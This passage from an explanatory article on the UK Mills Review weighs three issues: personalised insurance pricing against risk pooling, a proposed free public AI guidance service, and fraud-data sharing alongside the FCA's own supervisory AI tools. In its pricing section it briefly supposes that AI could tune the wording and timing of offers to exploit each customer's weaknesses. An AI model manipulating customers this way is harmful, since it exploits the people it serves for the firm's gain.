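| Price if each group pays for its own risk | £400 | £2,400 | £50,000 |

With separate prices, 95 people save £100 each and five pay £1,900 more. One of the five is a hospital cleaner who cannot afford the new £2,400 premium. She cannot legally drive without insurance, and no buses run when her shift ends. The model has made no mistake, and the insurer earns no more than before.

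An insurer that disliked this result might have to accept it anyway. Glen suggested that a new firm with better data could undercut the others by refusing to share the risk. If it offered the 95 drivers a price of £400, they would leave, and the original insurer would keep only the five most expensive customers.

Wachter told the Treasury Committee that insurance is a bet in which insurers had started to "cheat", because they now know so much about the customer. She was especially concerned about unusual data, such as workout records from a health app, because regulators may not know what insurers infer from it. Lawrence added that regulators cannot see the data either. He thought society should take an interest once insurers price people finely enough, but did not claim to know where that point was.

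Andreeva pointed to the Consumer Duty as a protection, though she accepted that exclusion was still a big problem. She opposed making insurers disclose exactly what data they use, because people might then manipulate the system. She also said new data could help people with too little credit history for a lender to assess.

The Consumer Duty would probably not help the cleaner. It requires fair value, and £2,400 may be fair value for someone whose claims are likely to cost that much. FCA guidance could not change this. The government and Parliament have to decide whether other drivers or taxpayers should pay part of her premium.

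Guidance would be more useful if the insurer charged people more for reasons unrelated to risk. For example, it might learn that one of the 95 rarely compares quotes, and charge her £480 instead of £400. Mills warns that AI may make it harder to tell harmless personalisation from this kind of overcharging. AI could also adjust the wording and timing of an offer to exploit each customer's weaknesses.

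On risk pooling, Mills only reports the concerns of several respondents, who thought personalised pricing could be more accurate and efficient but could make insurance less affordable for people at higher risk. He calls for regulators to monitor outcomes across firms but does not propose a way to protect people like the cleaner.

### A free service for people who cannot pay for better AI

The Mills Review offers a more concrete step on unequal access to AI. It warns of a "two-tier market" in which people who pay for more capable AI get better answers and comparisons. A customer with a good AI agent might switch to a cheaper mortgage as soon as her fixed rate ends, while her neighbour with a free chatbot never hears about it. People who cannot or do not want to use AI could also get worse service if firms design everything around it.

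His seventh recommendation is that the FCA consider bringing organisations together to develop a free AI service for information, guidance and support. It could cover pensions, savings, debt, scams and how to complain. The FCA would act as convenor and sponsor. The Money and Pensions Service, a public body that already provides free guidance, might run it.

Mills leaves open who would own the service and who would pay for it. He suggests several ways to deliver it:

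- combining existing services behind one interface
- commissioning an outside company
- letting the industry run it under public-interest governance

Existing public services may not have the money or expertise to keep up with commercial AI. Using an outside supplier could make the service dependent on one of the companies it was meant to offer an alternative to. Banks might be reluctant to fund a tool that tells customers to move their savings elsewhere. Mills acknowledges that the partners may have different incentives, but leaves them to agree on funding and responsibilities.

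The service might also fail to reach many of the people it is meant for. In Mills's survey, those who said nothing would persuade them to use AI for their finances tended to be older and poorer. If the service offered only guidance, it could explain a customer's pension options but not recommend one, while unregulated chatbots could still make recommendations. The service would provide useful, reliable information, but it could not make the cleaner's insurance affordable.

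It is unclear whether this is among the six recommendations that the FCA says it is building into its work.

### Fraud and the FCA's own AI

When Dame Harriett Baldwin asked at the June hearing how secure people's data was, Wachter also warned about fraud. She told the Treasury Committee that a criminal needs only a very short recording of someone's voice to make a convincing phone call. Generative AI can also write far better scam emails than the ones most people have learned to ignore. Mills similarly expects AI mainly to make familiar frauds faster, cheaper and more persuasive, rather than to create wholly new kinds of crime.

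He makes a strong case for sharing information faster. Suppose a criminal clones a man's voice, phones his mother and asks her to send £3,000 immediately. The phone company can see that the same number has called 200 strangers that morning. Her bank sees one unusual payment. The receiving bank sees a new account taking payments from several people who have never paid it before. None of them can be sure alone that this is fraud, but they could probably stop the payment if they shared what they knew before the money was gone.

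Mills says organisations share information slowly and inconsistently, partly because they use different data standards and are unsure what the law allows. He cites a government paper of March 2026 that called the present system "a complex patchwork". He wants firms and public bodies to agree on a minimum set of warning signs, collect them in the same way and link them directly to action. Otherwise, he says, they may produce more analysis without stopping fraud any sooner.

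The FCA cannot do this alone, because it has no authority over phone companies' ordinary business and cannot change the law on data sharing by itself. Mills's second recommendation is that the FCA keep strengthening its work with other authorities and the private sector, which is sensible but not very specific.

Sharing suspicions can also spread mistakes. Wachter warned that fraud-detection software had led to false accusations in Sweden, the Netherlands and the UK. Even quite accurate software can do this, because most payments are genuine. Suppose 100 payments in a million are fraudulent. A tool that catches 90 of them and wrongly flags one in every 1,000 genuine payments will flag about 1,000 genuine payments, so around 11 in every 12 flagged payments will be genuine. If banks shared those flags without checking them, an innocent customer could lose access to several accounts at once.

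Mills's sixth recommendation is for the FCA to build its own AI tools to help it authorise and supervise firms and find patterns across the market. If 40 firms each received three complaints about the same fake investment, each firm might think them unimportant, but a tool that analysed all 120 would have a good chance of detecting the scam. The tools could also compare prices and customer outcomes, which might reveal some of the exclusion that individual firms miss.

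Mills would let these tools automate routine, low-risk work and operate up to level 4 of his autonomy spectrum, where a person still approves each action. They could draft a request for information, for example, but human supervisors would decide whether to intervene or take enforcement action. The FCA would also have to meet the standards it expects of firms, including being able to explain its use of AI.

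This is a sensible limit, though it depends on supervisors having time to question the AI's output. The tools would also need prompt, well-organised data from firms. Mills expects small firms to need longer to provide it, so the FCA might be slowest to notice fraud against those firms' customers.

Mills's answer on fraud is the most concrete of the three, because the FCA could start building these tools itself. They should also be easier to fund than a free public service. Lawrence complained to the Treasury Committee that the government had given regulators only £9 million to adapt to AI, compared with £100 million for its AI safety institute, but Glen pointed out that the FCA raises its own money through levies. The tools would mainly help the FCA find scams and warn firms about them. The bank would still have to stop the mother's £3,000 payment, probably within minutes, using whatever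 information others had been able to share.
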